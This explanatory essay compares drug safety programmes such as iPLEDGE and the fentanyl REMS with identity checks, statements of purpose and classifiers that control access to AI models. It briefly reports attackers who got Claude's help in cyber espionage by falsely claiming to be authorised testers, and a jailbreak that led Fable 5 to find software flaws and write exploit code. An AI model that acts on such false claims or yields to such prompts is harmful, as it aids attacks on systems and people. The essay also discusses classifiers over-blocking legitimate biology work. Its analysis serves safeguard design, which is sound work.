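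Reported pregnancies among isotretinoin patients did fall nationwide. The Harvard Gazette's *Study finds high-risk pregnancies persist despite screening* describes a Brigham and Women's Hospital study of two decades of reports to FDA. Reported pregnancies peaked at 768 in 2006 and then settled at 218 to 310 a year after 2011. But 2006 was also iPLEDGE's first year, when doctors had newly promised to report pregnancies, so some of the peak may reflect more complete reporting. The researchers note that teenage pregnancy was falling nationally and long-acting contraception was spreading. Doctors also wrote fewer isotretinoin prescriptions after iPLEDGE began, which would lower the count even if each patient's risk stayed the same.

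The manufacturers' rate is much lower than Kaiser's. IPMG reports less than one pregnancy per 1,000 patients since the programme's twelfth year. It compares this with 45 unintended pregnancies per 1,000 American women and girls aged 15 to 44, but acknowledges that the two figures are not directly comparable. Canada is a better comparison because its pregnancy prevention programme is voluntary. A study of four provinces, summarised in *Using Natural Language Processing to Examine the Uptake, Content, and Readability*, found between 186 and 367 pregnancies during treatment among 59,271 female patients, depending on how the researchers defined a pregnancy. That is 3.1 to 6.2 per 1,000 patients, several times IPMG's figure.

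Most of that gap may come from how pregnancies were counted. The Canadian patients took 102,308 courses, so their rate was roughly 1.8 to 3.6 pregnancies per 1,000 courses. Kaiser's rate under iPLEDGE, 2.67, is in the middle of that range. Researchers at Kaiser and in Canada looked for pregnancies in health records, while iPLEDGE counts those that its tests detect or that somebody reports. The studies may define a course or an exposure differently, so comparing them cannot prove that a compulsory registry does no better than a voluntary programme. The comparison does give good reason to doubt that a compulsory registry does many times better.

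The registry seems to be better at ending exposure early than at preventing it. In the programme's sixteenth year, IPMG recorded 184 pregnancies with certain or possible exposure. Monthly pregnancy tests helped limit exposure to a median of 16.5 days among the 124 pregnancies for which IPMG knew its length. These pregnancies occurred even though the programme had registered the patients and nearly all its patients passed the monthly quiz on contraception and birth defects at the first attempt. At a 2011 meeting, the chair of FDA's advisers suggested that the programme might have "maximized our ability to control people" and that some failures would occur regardless.

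### Learning about a harm after approval

iPLEDGE has been weak at collecting outcomes. A patient who becomes pregnant can join a separate pregnancy registry, but only by consenting, and in March 2023 FDA's advisers wanted to know why patients were not joining, according to Citeline's *iPLEDGE REMS*. That November, FDA told the manufacturers to stop documenting how each pregnancy ended and whether the child was healthy. Little was lost scientifically, because everybody already knew that isotretinoin causes birth defects.

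Outcome data matter far more when doctors don't yet know which patients are in danger. Natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis and Crohn's disease, reached the American market in 2004. Three patients from its trials then developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), an often fatal brain infection that occurs when the JC virus, which many people carry harmlessly, becomes active while the immune system is suppressed. Two of the three died, and the manufacturer, Biogen Idec, withdrew the drug in February 2005. *Anti-Integrin Therapy for Multiple Sclerosis* describes its return to the market in June 2006, after a review of everyone who had taken it in trials.

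Natalizumab returned to the American market with a registry called TOUCH, in which patients, their doctors and infusion centres all enrol. Doctors must report every case of PML, a serious brain infection, and re-examine patients on a fixed schedule. From an ordinary side-effect report, the regulator learns that one patient fell ill. TOUCH also records how many people took the drug and how long each had been taking it, which the regulator needs to calculate the risk.

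Surveillance after 2006 found that the risk of progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML) was higher in patients who had antibodies to the JC virus, had earlier taken drugs that suppress the immune system, or had used natalizumab for a long time, especially beyond two years. By early 2012 doctors worldwide had confirmed 212 cases among about 100,000 patients, or roughly two per 1,000. The risk was below one in 10,000 for patients without the antibodies and about one in 90 for patients with all three risk factors. These figures also drew on studies outside TOUCH, and the antibody finding required stored blood samples because doctors cannot tell from an enrolment form who carries the virus. Doctors could now keep low-risk patients on the drug and move high-risk patients to another treatment.

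Once a registry exists, doctors can also use it to look for other harms. *Melanoma complicating treatment with natalizumab for multiple sclerosis*, from a research network that investigates adverse drug reactions, outlines an extension of the TOUCH rules to skin cancer. Doctors would check patients' moles at three and six months, then every six months, and report melanoma as well as PML.

Nobody keeps this kind of registry for AI models. A provider that verifies its users knows how many people have a restricted capability and how long they have had it, information that case reports on drugs lack. But it seldom learns of injuries, because the people injured are usually not its users. Verified names would still help if someone discovered a new kind of misuse a year from now, because the provider could search its old records for the pattern and identify the account holders.

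### Know Your Scientist

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require banks to verify customers' identities, refuse anyone on a sanctions list and watch for suspicious transactions. Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, adapt these rules to AI tools that design proteins and other biological sequences. They propose a three-tier system that assesses users as well as outputs, because people can get round keyword filters, comparisons with known pathogens miss new designs, and nobody can reliably predict whether an unfamiliar protein will be harmful.

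In the first tier, a researcher applies through a university, hospital, laboratory or company, which confirms the person's identity, role and purpose and accepts responsibility for them. The company or laboratory that hosts the tool keeps a list of institutions it trusts to do this, and it requires stricter oversight from them for riskier tools, such as a model that designs whole genomes, than for a small protein model. Someone with no affiliation needs a sponsor, and under this scheme a refusal to sponsor counts as a warning sign. Hosts also turn away anyone on the American government's lists of sanctioned persons, terrorist organisations and restricted foreign entities, and anyone convicted under biological weapons laws.

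In the second tier, software compares each sequence the tool generates with known pathogens and hazardous functions. In the paper's example, a researcher working on flu vaccines generates designs that naturally resemble parts of the virus. A reviewer would check the declared project and let the work continue. If someone who had declared an interest in mitochondrial genomes produced the same sequences, the host could freeze them and open an inquiry.

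In the third tier, the host monitors each user over months for repeated flags, odd patterns of access, and work that drifts from the stated purpose. No single event is enough to suspend an account. Once the accumulated signals pass a threshold, a person must review the case before anyone suspends the account.

The design does two of a registry's three jobs. The institution's endorsement blocks unapproved users, and the verified name ties requests to a person. But screening and monitoring record what a user asked for, not what the user did with it, so the design has no counterpart to TOUCH. It could perhaps acquire one, because a university may hear of a laboratory accident or misconduct case that the host would never see. The design calls for institutions to deal with misconduct but does not call for them to report it to the host.

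Feldman and colleagues argue that the scheme needs no new law and would inconvenience researchers little, since most would apply once and carry on working. They point out that banks check every customer and still process enormous numbers of payments. The comparison is fair evidence about inconvenience, but it doesn't measure how much crime the checks prevent. They accept that their scheme cannot control tools people run on their own machines, that a hostile state could set up a front institution, and that a careful insider might go unnoticed. They leave review times and appeals to each host.

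### Four levels of verification

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks, has a more detailed scheme for the same kind of tool. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) sorts tools into four risk levels and lists the checks users must pass for each. Each level also includes the checks from the levels below it.

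| Risk level | Example of a tool | Before the user downloads the full model | Before the user gets hosted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | No checks | No checks |
| 2, low | A general model of protein or genome sequences, not validated in a laboratory | Automated check of email or phone; affiliation with a relevant institution or group | No checks |
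| 3, medium | Designs variants of a common gene-therapy virus that escape immunity | Also a call or government ID; evidence of belonging to the scientific community; a training module, if one exists | The level 2 checks |
| 4, high | Trained on high-risk pathogen genomes and validated with new laboratory data | Also project plans, shown by grant papers, institutional oversight or a colleague's confirmation | The level 3 checks |

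Users of hosted models face lighter checks because the host can monitor what they do. Even a count of queries can reveal unusual use, and the host can ask its heaviest users for more proof. Someone who downloads a level 4 model passes the strictest checks once and then works unobserved, under a licence that forbids sharing the model. Feldman and colleagues would not release such a tool at all, which looks safer because checks made before a download cannot show how the tool is used afterwards.

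The training module at level 3 would add something the cybersecurity programmes lack. In other respects the framework requires less than existing practice. Companies that make DNA to order often ask for a biosafety officer's signed approval before filling a high-risk order, which goes beyond level 4. Carter and Butchello based their checks on a workshop and on interviews with developers and biosecurity experts, so the checks are informed judgement, and nobody has yet tested them against impostors.

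Several interviewees worried about fairness. An established university can produce an institutional address, a publication list and a grant number in minutes. A new company or a small laboratory in a poorer country may be just as honest but have none of these. One interviewee wanted a person rather than software to weigh unusual cases. That would help, but it takes staff time, which academic developers in particular lack.

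### What a verified name can do

Verifying users' names deters people who have something to lose, such as a scientist who knows that a host can trace a request to them and their employer. It also helps investigators, although a name leads them only to the account holder, who may have shared or sold the login. Finally, it keeps out people whom a court or government has already identified as dangerous.

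But those lists are short and contain only people who have been caught. Someone planning a first offence has a clean record, a real passport and possibly a real job, and can pass an identity check without lying. A patient at the first isotretinoin visit can too, but iPLEDGE also requires pregnancy tests, which revealed the 516 pregnancies. Identity is easy to prove but only loosely related to the danger, so an identity check works best as a basis for later monitoring, which is its role in both biology proposals.

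Identity checks also do little to stop an applicant refused by one provider from going to another. OpenAI and Anthropic each vet their own applicants, so someone turned down by one company can apply to the other the same day. iPLEDGE avoids this problem because all the manufacturers use one database.

### Records pooled across suppliers

American states face the same problem with opioids and other controlled drugs, and use prescription drug monitoring programmes to deal with it. When a pharmacy dispenses a controlled drug, it reports the patient, the prescriber, the drug and the quantity to a state database, usually within a day or so. Doctors and pharmacists can look a patient up before they prescribe or dispense, and many states require doctors to do so for opioids. The database lets them see that a person is getting oxycodone from four doctors and filling the prescriptions at four pharmacies,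 even though each supply looks ordinary by itself. Most states also exchange records with other states.

These programmes work differently from iPLEDGE. A clinician reads the patient's history and decides, and can allow for an innocent explanation, such as a house move or surgery. Patients do not enrol, and the database does not authorise anything. The state runs the database, which covers every maker of the drugs concerned.

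AI models seem to have no equivalent. Developers close accounts for misuse and sometimes warn other companies about a particular attacker. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed in 2025 to exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities. This helps them learn about methods of attack, but it does not give them a database in which to look up an applicant.

Feldman and colleagues propose something closer to a registry. When a host of biological tools revokes someone's access for misuse, that person or institution would go on an exclusion list that other hosts can read. Feldman and colleagues think the list would also make hosts more willing to revoke access, because a company may hesitate to expel a paying customer who can move to a competitor.

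Unlike a pharmacy's factual record of the tablets it supplied, an entry on an exclusion list records a company's judgement, which may be wrong. Some of OpenAI's Blue members lost access because of a technical fault, which could have locked them out everywhere if other companies had relied on a shared list. Any shared list therefore needs a stated reason and an expiry date for each entry, and someone independent to hear appeals, but the proposal leaves appeals to the individual hosts.

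An exclusion list would also miss people who get a drug from several pharmacies, the pattern that monitoring programmes are best at finding. None of the four pharmacies refused the oxycodone, so a list of refusals would be empty. An AI user could similarly divide a harmful project among several providers, giving each a part that looks harmless. To detect this, providers would have to pool records of what people asked for, which reveal far more than a pharmacy's record of thirty tablets. A more modest version would record only which verified people hold restricted access and with which providers. A provider could then ask an applicant who already has access with two others why they want a third.

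### What a register exposes

For each patient who can become pregnant, iPLEDGE records a monthly pregnancy test result and either the method of contraception or a statement that the patient is abstinent. Since the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, prosecutors in some states could take an interest in a record of a pregnancy that did not lead to a birth. The FDA said it dropped the pregnancy outcome data because of the burden on patients and doctors, but the change also leaves less data to leak or subpoena.

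Legal limits on who may see a registry do not always hold. Oregon required federal drug agents to get a court order before searching its prescription monitoring database. The agents used administrative subpoenas, which do not need a judge's prior approval, and in 2017 a federal appeals court ruled that federal law overrode the state's requirement. The ruling also affected patients whose prescriptions were already in the database.

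AI providers' records can be even more revealing, because they join a legal name, and sometimes a copy of a passport, to the full text of the person's requests. A penetration tester's requests may describe flaws that a client has not yet repaired, so a thief could use the log as a list of targets. A biologist's log may contain unpublished designs and show which laboratory works on which pathogen. One expert interviewed by Carter and Butchello said that some scientists may be reluctant to identify themselves because they fear their research interests could make them a target for funding cuts or intimidation. Interviewees also thought that foreign scientists might avoid a platform run by the American government. Feldman and colleagues do not list privacy among the limitations of their scheme, although its monitoring tier depends on a long record of each named researcher's work.

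The simplest protection is to collect less information. Carter and Butchello require no identification for the lowest-risk tools, or for hosted use of tools one level up. Another protection is to leave the documents with an organisation that already has them. If a university has checked a researcher's identity, the host may need only the university's confirmation and a reference number, which the university can match to a person in a serious case. Cryptographers have built credentials that let a user prove one fact, such as a current post at an approved laboratory, without giving a name. They have also devised ways for two companies to find the entries their lists share without revealing the others, which would suit a register of refused applicants.

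Deleting old records also protects users, but some harms are recognised late. Natalizumab's risks became clear only after patients had taken it for years, and a provider that erases its logs after a month cannot search them when someone recognises a new form of misuse a year later. Keeping only the requests that a classifier flagged would not solve this, since the classifier would mostly miss a harm that nobody anticipated. A provider could instead keep the full log of its most dangerous tier for a fixed period, store users' names separately, and require an outside party's agreement before anyone links the names to the log.

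## Safe-use conditions and statements of intended use

An identity check can establish who a person is, but not whether it is safe to supply them today. Restricted drug programmes require separate evidence of that, and some of it is much more reliable than the rest. A laboratory test can show that a patient is pregnant regardless of what she and her doctor have written down, while a signed form records only what someone was willing to state. *Physician experiences with and perceptions of risk evaluation and mitigation strategy programs* gives two examples of what a REMS can require before a pharmacy dispenses a drug: screening blood tests and evidence that the patient is taking birth control. A third party can check the blood test result, but the evidence of birth control is often only the patient's word. iPLEDGE requires both, and its pregnancy tests kept some pregnant patients from starting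 the drug.

AI developers rely mostly on statements of intended use. The REMS for fast-acting fentanyl also relied mostly on statements for nine years, and researchers later compared what doctors had signed with what patients had been taking.

### Fentanyl on a signature

Transmucosal immediate-release fentanyls (TIRFs) are lozenges, tablets, films and sprays that deliver fentanyl quickly through the lining of the mouth or nose. FDA approved them only for sudden flares of cancer pain in patients who already take opioids around the clock and have become tolerant, meaning that their bodies have adapted to opioids. In anyone else, a dose can stop their breathing. The labelling defines tolerance as taking opioids for at least a week at doses such as 60 mg of oral morphine a day, 30 mg of oral oxycodone a day, or a skin patch that releases 25 micrograms of fentanyl an hour.

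Patients who qualify as opioid-tolerant have been collecting strong opioids from a pharmacy, so insurers and state monitoring databases usually have a record. The TIRF programme, which FDA approved in December 2011 and took full effect in March 2012, did not require anyone to check these records. Doctors and pharmacists took a course and enrolled, wholesalers agreed to ship only to enrolled pharmacies, and the doctor and patient signed an agreement that they had to renew every two years.

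Doctors signing that agreement at first declared, "My patient is opioid tolerant." The manufacturers' joint group and some enrolled doctors complained that such requirements unduly restricted clinical judgement. After the first year's assessment, FDA replaced the sentence with one that began "I understand that patients considered opioid tolerant are those who" and then listed the doses. Someone could have checked the original claim against pharmacy records, but a doctor could truthfully sign the new sentence even for a patient who had never taken an opioid.

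### Two studies of the programme

Fleischman, Auth and colleagues (2019), in *Association of a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy Program With Transmucosal Fentanyl*, used records that the programme had not examined. They studied the 99,601 TIRF prescriptions, for 10,472 patients, paid for from 2010 through 2014 by Medicare's drug plans, which cover older and disabled Americans. For each patient's first TIRF prescription, they calculated the average daily amount of opioids the patient had collected over the previous 7, 14, 30, 60 and 90 days and compared these averages with the thresholds in the programme's training material. They then fitted separate trends to the months before and after March 2012. This design, an interrupted time series, uses the earlier trend to forecast what would have happened without the programme.

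Before the programme began, an average of 30% of first prescriptions went to patients without known tolerance. When it began, that share fell by 22.5% in relative terms (margin of error 6% to 36%), to about 23%. It then kept falling by 1.98% a month. If that pace held to the end of 2014, the share would have been roughly 10% by then.

The programme's other effects faded or never appeared. Total TIRF prescribing fell by 26.7% immediately, but began rising about a year later and returned to near its old level, although fewer doctors were writing the prescriptions. The increase coincided with the growing use of Subsys, a fentanyl spray. Fleischman and colleagues cite press reports that its manufacturer, Insys, helped doctors and patients through the programme's requirements, and prosecutors later charged the company's founder with racketeering. A company that profits from each prescription can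 easily help with a form, but would find it much harder to find patients with a history of opioid use. Two-thirds of the patients had no cancer diagnosis in the year of their prescription, and in the main analysis the programme had no clear effect on the share of prescriptions they received.

Rollman, Heyward and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of the FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy*, judged the same programme far more harshly. They obtained 4,877 pages of FDA documents through a freedom of information request, including the manufacturers' assessments for the first five years. The manufacturers had surveyed about 300 enrolled doctors a year. At twelve months, 87.4% of respondents knew that TIRFs are dangerous for patients without tolerance. But fewer than 6% of the doctors invited had replied before the surveys closed, and each respondent was paid $125.

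In 2015 the FDA asked the manufacturers to check insurance claims as well. They found that 12,916 of 25,322 TIRF patients, or 51%, were not opioid-tolerant. A year later they broke the figure down by product, and it ranged from 34.6% to 55.4%. Over the same years the manufacturers reported no case of a doctor prescribing a TIRF to a patient without tolerance, and they removed no doctor for it, although their plan for handling violations listed this one. They had been relying on routine programme reports, the enrolment database and call-centre reports, and doctors were unlikely to call in to report their own violations.

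The two studies partly answer different questions. Fleischman and colleagues ask whether prescribing improved, and they compare it with figures from before the programme. Rollman and colleagues ask whether the programme achieved its stated aim of keeping TIRFs away from patients without tolerance. The manufacturers' reports had no figures from before 2012, so they cannot show whether matters would have been worse without the programme.

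That does not explain why one study points to roughly one in ten patients by late 2014 and the other to half of patients a year later. Much of the difference probably comes from how each study defined tolerance. Fleischman and colleagues counted a patient as tolerant if the average dose reached the threshold over any of the study's five periods, including the longest. The manufacturers counted a patient as tolerant only if a prescription covered at least seven continuous days at a sufficient dose immediately before the TIRF. A patient who took large doses until a month ago and then stopped could pass the first test but would fail the second. The second test reflects the danger better, because tolerance fades once a patient stops, but someone finishing tablets from an older prescription would also fail it. FDA told the manufacturers in 2017 to validate their method. The patients differed too,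 since Medicare's TIRF users were mostly disabled people under 65, and the manufacturers used claims from other health plans.

The improvement that Fleischman and colleagues found is probably real, because they applied the same definition before and after March 2012. Other measures from those years, such as wider use of the states' monitoring databases, may have caused some of it. The true level is less certain, but even the lowest figure for any product in the fifth year, 34.6%, is very high for a condition that was supposed to have no exceptions.

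### From signed forms to documented tolerance

The Office of Inspector General at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) audits FDA and had criticised its oversight of REMS in 2013. Its later report, *FDA's Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies* (2020), examined why years of assessments had been so inconclusive and found that manufacturers had often measured the wrong thing. They submitted surveys of whether doctors knew that switching patients between TIRF products was risky, not data on whether doctors switched them safely. They submitted reports of side effects as evidence on tolerance, though these don't record whether the patient was tolerant. They also pooled figures for all the products, which can hide a problem with one of them.

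FDA responded each time by asking for better data, and took more than three years to ask for the claims analysis. In its review of the fifth-year report, FDA concluded that the programme was failing its overall goal. The agency's own analysis suggested that abuse of TIRFs, adjusted for the number of prescriptions, had risen since the programme began. The inspector general concluded that a REMS that relies mainly on educating doctors works slowly and that a manufacturer's marketing can undo it.

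The programme existed to ensure that patients were opioid-tolerant, but there was no settled way to count those who were not. The inspector general puts the share of non-tolerant patients in the fourth-year assessment at 42%, while Rollman and colleagues report 51% from the same assessment. The difference may be because the 42% refers to patients' first TIRF prescription.

In December 2020 FDA approved a version of the TIRF REMS that required doctors to document the patient's opioid tolerance with every outpatient prescription and pharmacies to verify it before dispensing, according to FDA's *Questions and Answers*. In a notice to pharmacies, the TIRF REMS Access Program (2021) suggested checking the state monitoring database, the pharmacy's own records and the programme's data, none of which the prescribing doctor controls. Every outpatient also joined a registry that tracks overdose, misuse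 and accidental exposure. The new rules took effect on 29 March 2021.

FDA had also narrowed the programme's aim. The revised goals no longer said that TIRFs should go "only to appropriate patients", and the inspector general feared doctors might read the omission as permission to prescribe them for ordinary pain. FDA said the programme existed to ensure opioid tolerance, not necessarily to stop prescribing for other kinds of pain. It kept the tolerance condition, which pharmacists could verify from records, and dropped the one about appropriate patients.

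It is hard to tell how well the stricter version worked. In August 2024 the manufacturers announced that they would stop making TIRFs at the end of September, when fewer than 150 patients were still taking them. FDA says it did not ask them to stop. The number of patients may have been so low because the documentation rule turned away people who should never have had the drug, or because doctors gave up on a product that had become too much trouble.

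Spain also began with warnings and then built limits into the system itself. Its medicines agency warned doctors in 2018 to keep to the approved use of immediate-release fentanyl. *Appropriateness of Prescribing Transmucosal Immediate-Release Fentanyl in the Emergency Room* summarises a study in the Valencia region, where two rounds of medication review and a warning letter reduced improper prescribing only modestly and temporarily. *Changes in the consumption of immediate-release fentanyl between 2018 and 2022* (Pozuelo, Abdala-Kuri and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Canary Islands government changed its electronic prescribing software in 2019, and that the health ministry restricted prescribing and dispensing in 2021.

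### What AI users declare

Everyone who uses a commercial AI model accepts the developer's use policy, which works much like the amended fentanyl form. The user confirms knowing the rules but makes no claim about any particular task. When someone wants a restricted capability, developers ask for more, mainly a statement of purpose and, in cybersecurity, a claim to have permission.

Permission matters in security testing because the technical work may be the same with or without it. Under the policy in OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, activity that could serve defence or attack becomes abuse if the user has malicious intent, lacks authorisation or goes beyond it. Members may test only systems that they own, operate or have explicit permission to test. A member's compliance therefore depends on an agreement with the system's owner that the model has no access to.

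The person who signs an OpenAI form for an organisation certifies, after diligent inquiry, that the form is accurate, and a false answer is a material breach of contract under OpenAI's terms. On the biology form, the applicant ticks a box for each safeguard the organisation has in place, and each tick counts as a warranty.

Anthropic asks for more documents, but most of them concern the organisation rather than the specific job. The contract or report a small testing firm submits shows only that a client once hired it. A company's in-house testers state that their tests are approved in advance, but they don't have to submit the approvals. Anthropic's listed grounds for refusal include doubt about who an organisation is or what it does, the risk that a government could compel it to hand over access, and work done mainly for military, intelligence or police customers. A company that raises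 none of these concerns could still use the model on a system it isn't authorised to test.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attackers who got help from the company's Claude model partly by falsely claiming to do defensive testing for a legitimate security firm. Anthropic believes a Chinese state-sponsored group directed them. The attackers made this false claim of permission to the model rather than on an application form.

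A signed form is harder to abuse than a typed claim, because it puts a name and some assets at risk. A bank or security company will take seriously OpenAI's demand that it cover third parties' losses. Signed terms also protect the developer. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), the report that set out differential access, warns that fear of liability may make developers hesitate to open risky capabilities without explicit approval from policymakers. But a promise to pay won't stop a spy using a stolen account or a shell company with no money. Most signers of the fentanyl forms were real doctors who could lose their licences, and the forms still failed often.

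Purpose is even harder to establish in biology. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that in 2026 the company cut off several users whose work resembled weapons research, without knowing whether any of them meant harm. Anthropic could not tell even from their prompts, so a statement of intended use on an application form would hardly have settled the question. *BioTIER* (2026), which sorts biological questions by how dangerous the answers are, recommends opening some of the restricted material to verified scientists under institutional oversight. It lists the difficulty of verifying intent as well as identity among the obstacles.

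### Evidence of purpose, from weak to strong

The fentanyl programme suggests a way to rank the evidence an applicant might offer. Good evidence comes from a record that the applicant did not write and that someone who gains nothing from the approval can check. The table starts with the weakest evidence.

| Evidence | What a dishonest applicant needs | Use in cybersecurity | Use in biology |
|---|---|---|---|
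| Ticked box | A willingness to lie | Makes the rules known and gives grounds for removal | The same |
| Named employer | A real job, or someone else's work account | Shows that the person may have a reason to do such work | More useful, since much of the work needs an institution's laboratory |
| Second signatory | A colleague who is complicit or careless | Strong if the owner of the target system signs | Strong if a biosafety officer outside the project signs |
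| Grant or contract | A forgery, or a real project as cover | A testing contract that names systems and dates, which the client confirms | A grant that the developer can find in the funder's own database |
| Proof of control over the system | To have broken into it already | Strong for live systems | No equivalent |

A second signature adds little assurance when both signers want the same outcome. The doctor and the patient both signed the fentanyl agreement, but both wanted the prescription, and the patient had no reason to correct the doctor. When a security firm wants to use the model on customers' systems, Anthropic asks for the name of a company officer who signs off, but that officer works for the firm that will earn the fee. The customer would be a better signatory, provided that the developer finds the contact details independently of the applicant. OpenAI's extra terms for government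 work come closer to independent confirmation, since they limit access to an approved government mission, a government environment or infrastructure that a government has validated.

A grant or contract helps because somebody with money at stake has already reviewed the project. In biology, a developer can often look the grant up, and Carter and Butchello would accept grant papers as evidence for their highest-risk tools. But companies often pay for their own research, and a two-page summary written three years ago may not cover a laboratory's current work. A developer also can't use a grant to tell a dishonest insider from an honest colleague, because a vaccine project and a weapons project can need the same answer about the same virus. In cybersecurity, a contract can be much more exact. Testers normally agree in writing which machines they may attack and on which days, so a developer could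 compare the contract with the targets in the requests.

Proof of control requires no documents. The developer gives the applicant a random code, and the applicant puts it on the website or in its domain records, which normally only an administrator can edit. Companies that issue security certificates for websites routinely use this method. Anthropic already does something similar. A customer who reaches Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud must run a command that proves they administer the cloud account. This establishes control over the account where the model runs, but not over the system the customer wants to attack.

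Extending the check to targets looks feasible for the riskiest tiers. A testing firm would register each client system, the client would post the code, and an AI agent would work only against registered systems. An intruder who already controls a machine could also post the code, so the developer would still want to see the contract. The method would also slow testers down, and clients with thousands of machines would need to register whole networks at once.

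Much legitimate security work involves no authorization that could be registered. A researcher looking for flaws in a popular operating system can prove control of their own copy, but an exploit that works on that copy also works on everyone else's. A malware analyst has no owner to ask for permission. Bug bounty hunters are better placed, because companies publish the rules of their schemes and an AI developer can read them. An independent researcher who wants to study a widely used program without a client or a bounty scheme can offer only a name, a track record and a promise about intended use.

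The purpose of a biologist who has only designed proteins on a computer also can't be checked, because a biosafety officer approves laboratory work and may have nothing to approve before it begins. It may be better to control the place where the work happens. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) proposes this for the data that developers use to train biological models. Approved researchers would bring their code to a secure system that holds the data, and only results that passed a risk check could leave. Researchers and their institutions would also sign agreements that bind them to approved projects. These agreements are still only signed promises, but whoever runs the system can inspect what leaves it.

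A developer that has to rely on signatures can at least measure how often they are false. The TIRF manufacturers could have sampled insurance claims in the first year, but instead they counted the violations that people reported to them and found none. Anthropic requires members of its cyber programme to let it retain their data, with some exceptions, so it could pick tests from its logs at random and ask members to show the system owner's written permission for each. Some members might have innocent reasons for not finding a document, and clients might object to sharing it. The share of members who produced one would still be far more useful than a count of those caught.

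## Checks at the moment of supply and the records they leave

Doctors, patients and pharmacies enrol in a restricted drug programme in advance. The pharmacy then makes a final check before dispensing, and a patient who fails it does not receive the drug. A company that hosts an AI model can also check every request at the moment of supply. Both checks leave records, which are useful only if somebody reads them.

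### At the pharmacy counter

Under a strict REMS, such as the one for isotretinoin, the pharmacist confirms that the prescriber and the patient are enrolled, obtains an authorisation and dispenses a limited quantity. The authorisation reflects the record on the day of collection, though it is only as reliable as the information people have entered. The pharmacy also keeps a record that the manufacturer can audit.

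Pharmacy records help a manufacturer detect tablets that left the pharmacy without authorisation. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Lacks Comprehensive Data to Determine Whether REMS Improve Drug Safety* (2013) mentions periodic audits of the places that use a drug and a database of everyone certified to handle it. FDA asked one manufacturer to report how many pharmacies had lost their authorisation for breaking the rules, and to compare the amount shipped with the amount patients had ordered. If wholesalers send a pharmacy 500 packets in a year and the programme authorises 430, an auditor should find the other 70 on the shelf. If they are missing, the pharmacy has to account for them.

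### One request to Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which the company at first supplied only to its Glasswing partners. The two differ in their safeguards, mainly the classifiers between the user and the model.

The account determines which classifiers apply, so Anthropic checks it first. A Glasswing partner who asks Mythos 5 how to exploit a software flaw can get an answer, while an ordinary customer who asks Fable 5 the same thing triggers a classifier. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers cover offensive hacking techniques, much of advanced biology, some work on building frontier AI models, and distillation, in which someone uses a model's answers to train a competing one. The classifiers scan everything the model reads, including files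 and search results, so text the user never typed can cause a block.

If no classifier triggers, Fable 5 answers. Otherwise the request normally goes to a weaker model from Anthropic's Opus family. The user sees a notice, the reply names the model that wrote it, and the conversation stays with Opus until the user switches back. Opus has its own safeguards and may also block the request. A classifier can also interrupt Fable 5 partway through an answer.

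The process is less automatic for companies that build Claude into their own software. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that a blocked request returns a refusal by default, usually with a code identifying the subject. A developer who wants Opus to answer instead must request this in every call. Once a conversation has moved to Opus, later replies may not mark the switch in their text, so the developer has to check the usage record to learn which model answered.

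Anthropic keeps the request and the answer for 30 days, then deletes them unless its automated systems have flagged them or the law requires a copy. Those systems scan for signs of misuse, and a small group of approved reviewers may read the conversations they flag. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, every such reading is recorded in a log that the reviewers cannot alter. Anthropic can also cut off the account, as it did in 2026 with several users whose work resembled weapons research.

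The transfer to a weaker model has no counterpart in iPLEDGE, which either releases the isotretinoin or does not. It is an improvement because a wrongly blocked user still gets a fairly good answer. Each mistake does less harm, so the developer can block more widely. The user has to know about the transfer, though. At launch, Anthropic did not tell users when its safeguards against frontier AI development took effect. After complaints, the company told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff", apologised, and made the safeguards visible. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report on the model, records the change two days after release.

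Visible transfers also make models harder to evaluate. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test questions or passed them to Opus. Some testers withheld their private questions because Anthropic would have kept them for 30 days.

### How often the classifiers trigger, and how often they are wrong

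At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes both correct and mistaken blocks, so it is not an error rate. It also averages over large differences between users. A biologist saw transfers constantly because Anthropic had launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, while a novelist might never see one.

In August the company rewrote the rules for its biology classifier and retrained it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology transfers fell by about 85% in the company's own tests. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology now mostly get through, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus. Anthropic gives no comparable figure for dangerous questions that the new classifier lets through, and says only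 that it verified that the classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use material.

Anthropic counts a false positive only when the classifier triggers on material outside the scope the company has set. A vaccine researcher's question about a virus is inside that scope, so blocking it counts as a success even if the researcher is honest. An error rate based on this definition would therefore understate how often the classifiers stop legitimate work.

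Some of the errors are deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block anyway. The margin protects against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model or its classifiers into allowing something they should block. A jailbreak that gets just past the boundary reaches only the probably harmless material in the margin.

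Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak of this kind within days of launch. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including one from another American company and one from China, could do the same. It still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, and accepted that it would flag more harmless requests during ordinary coding. This widened the margin around cybersecurity a few weeks before the margin around biology narrowed. By the time of Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but the safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

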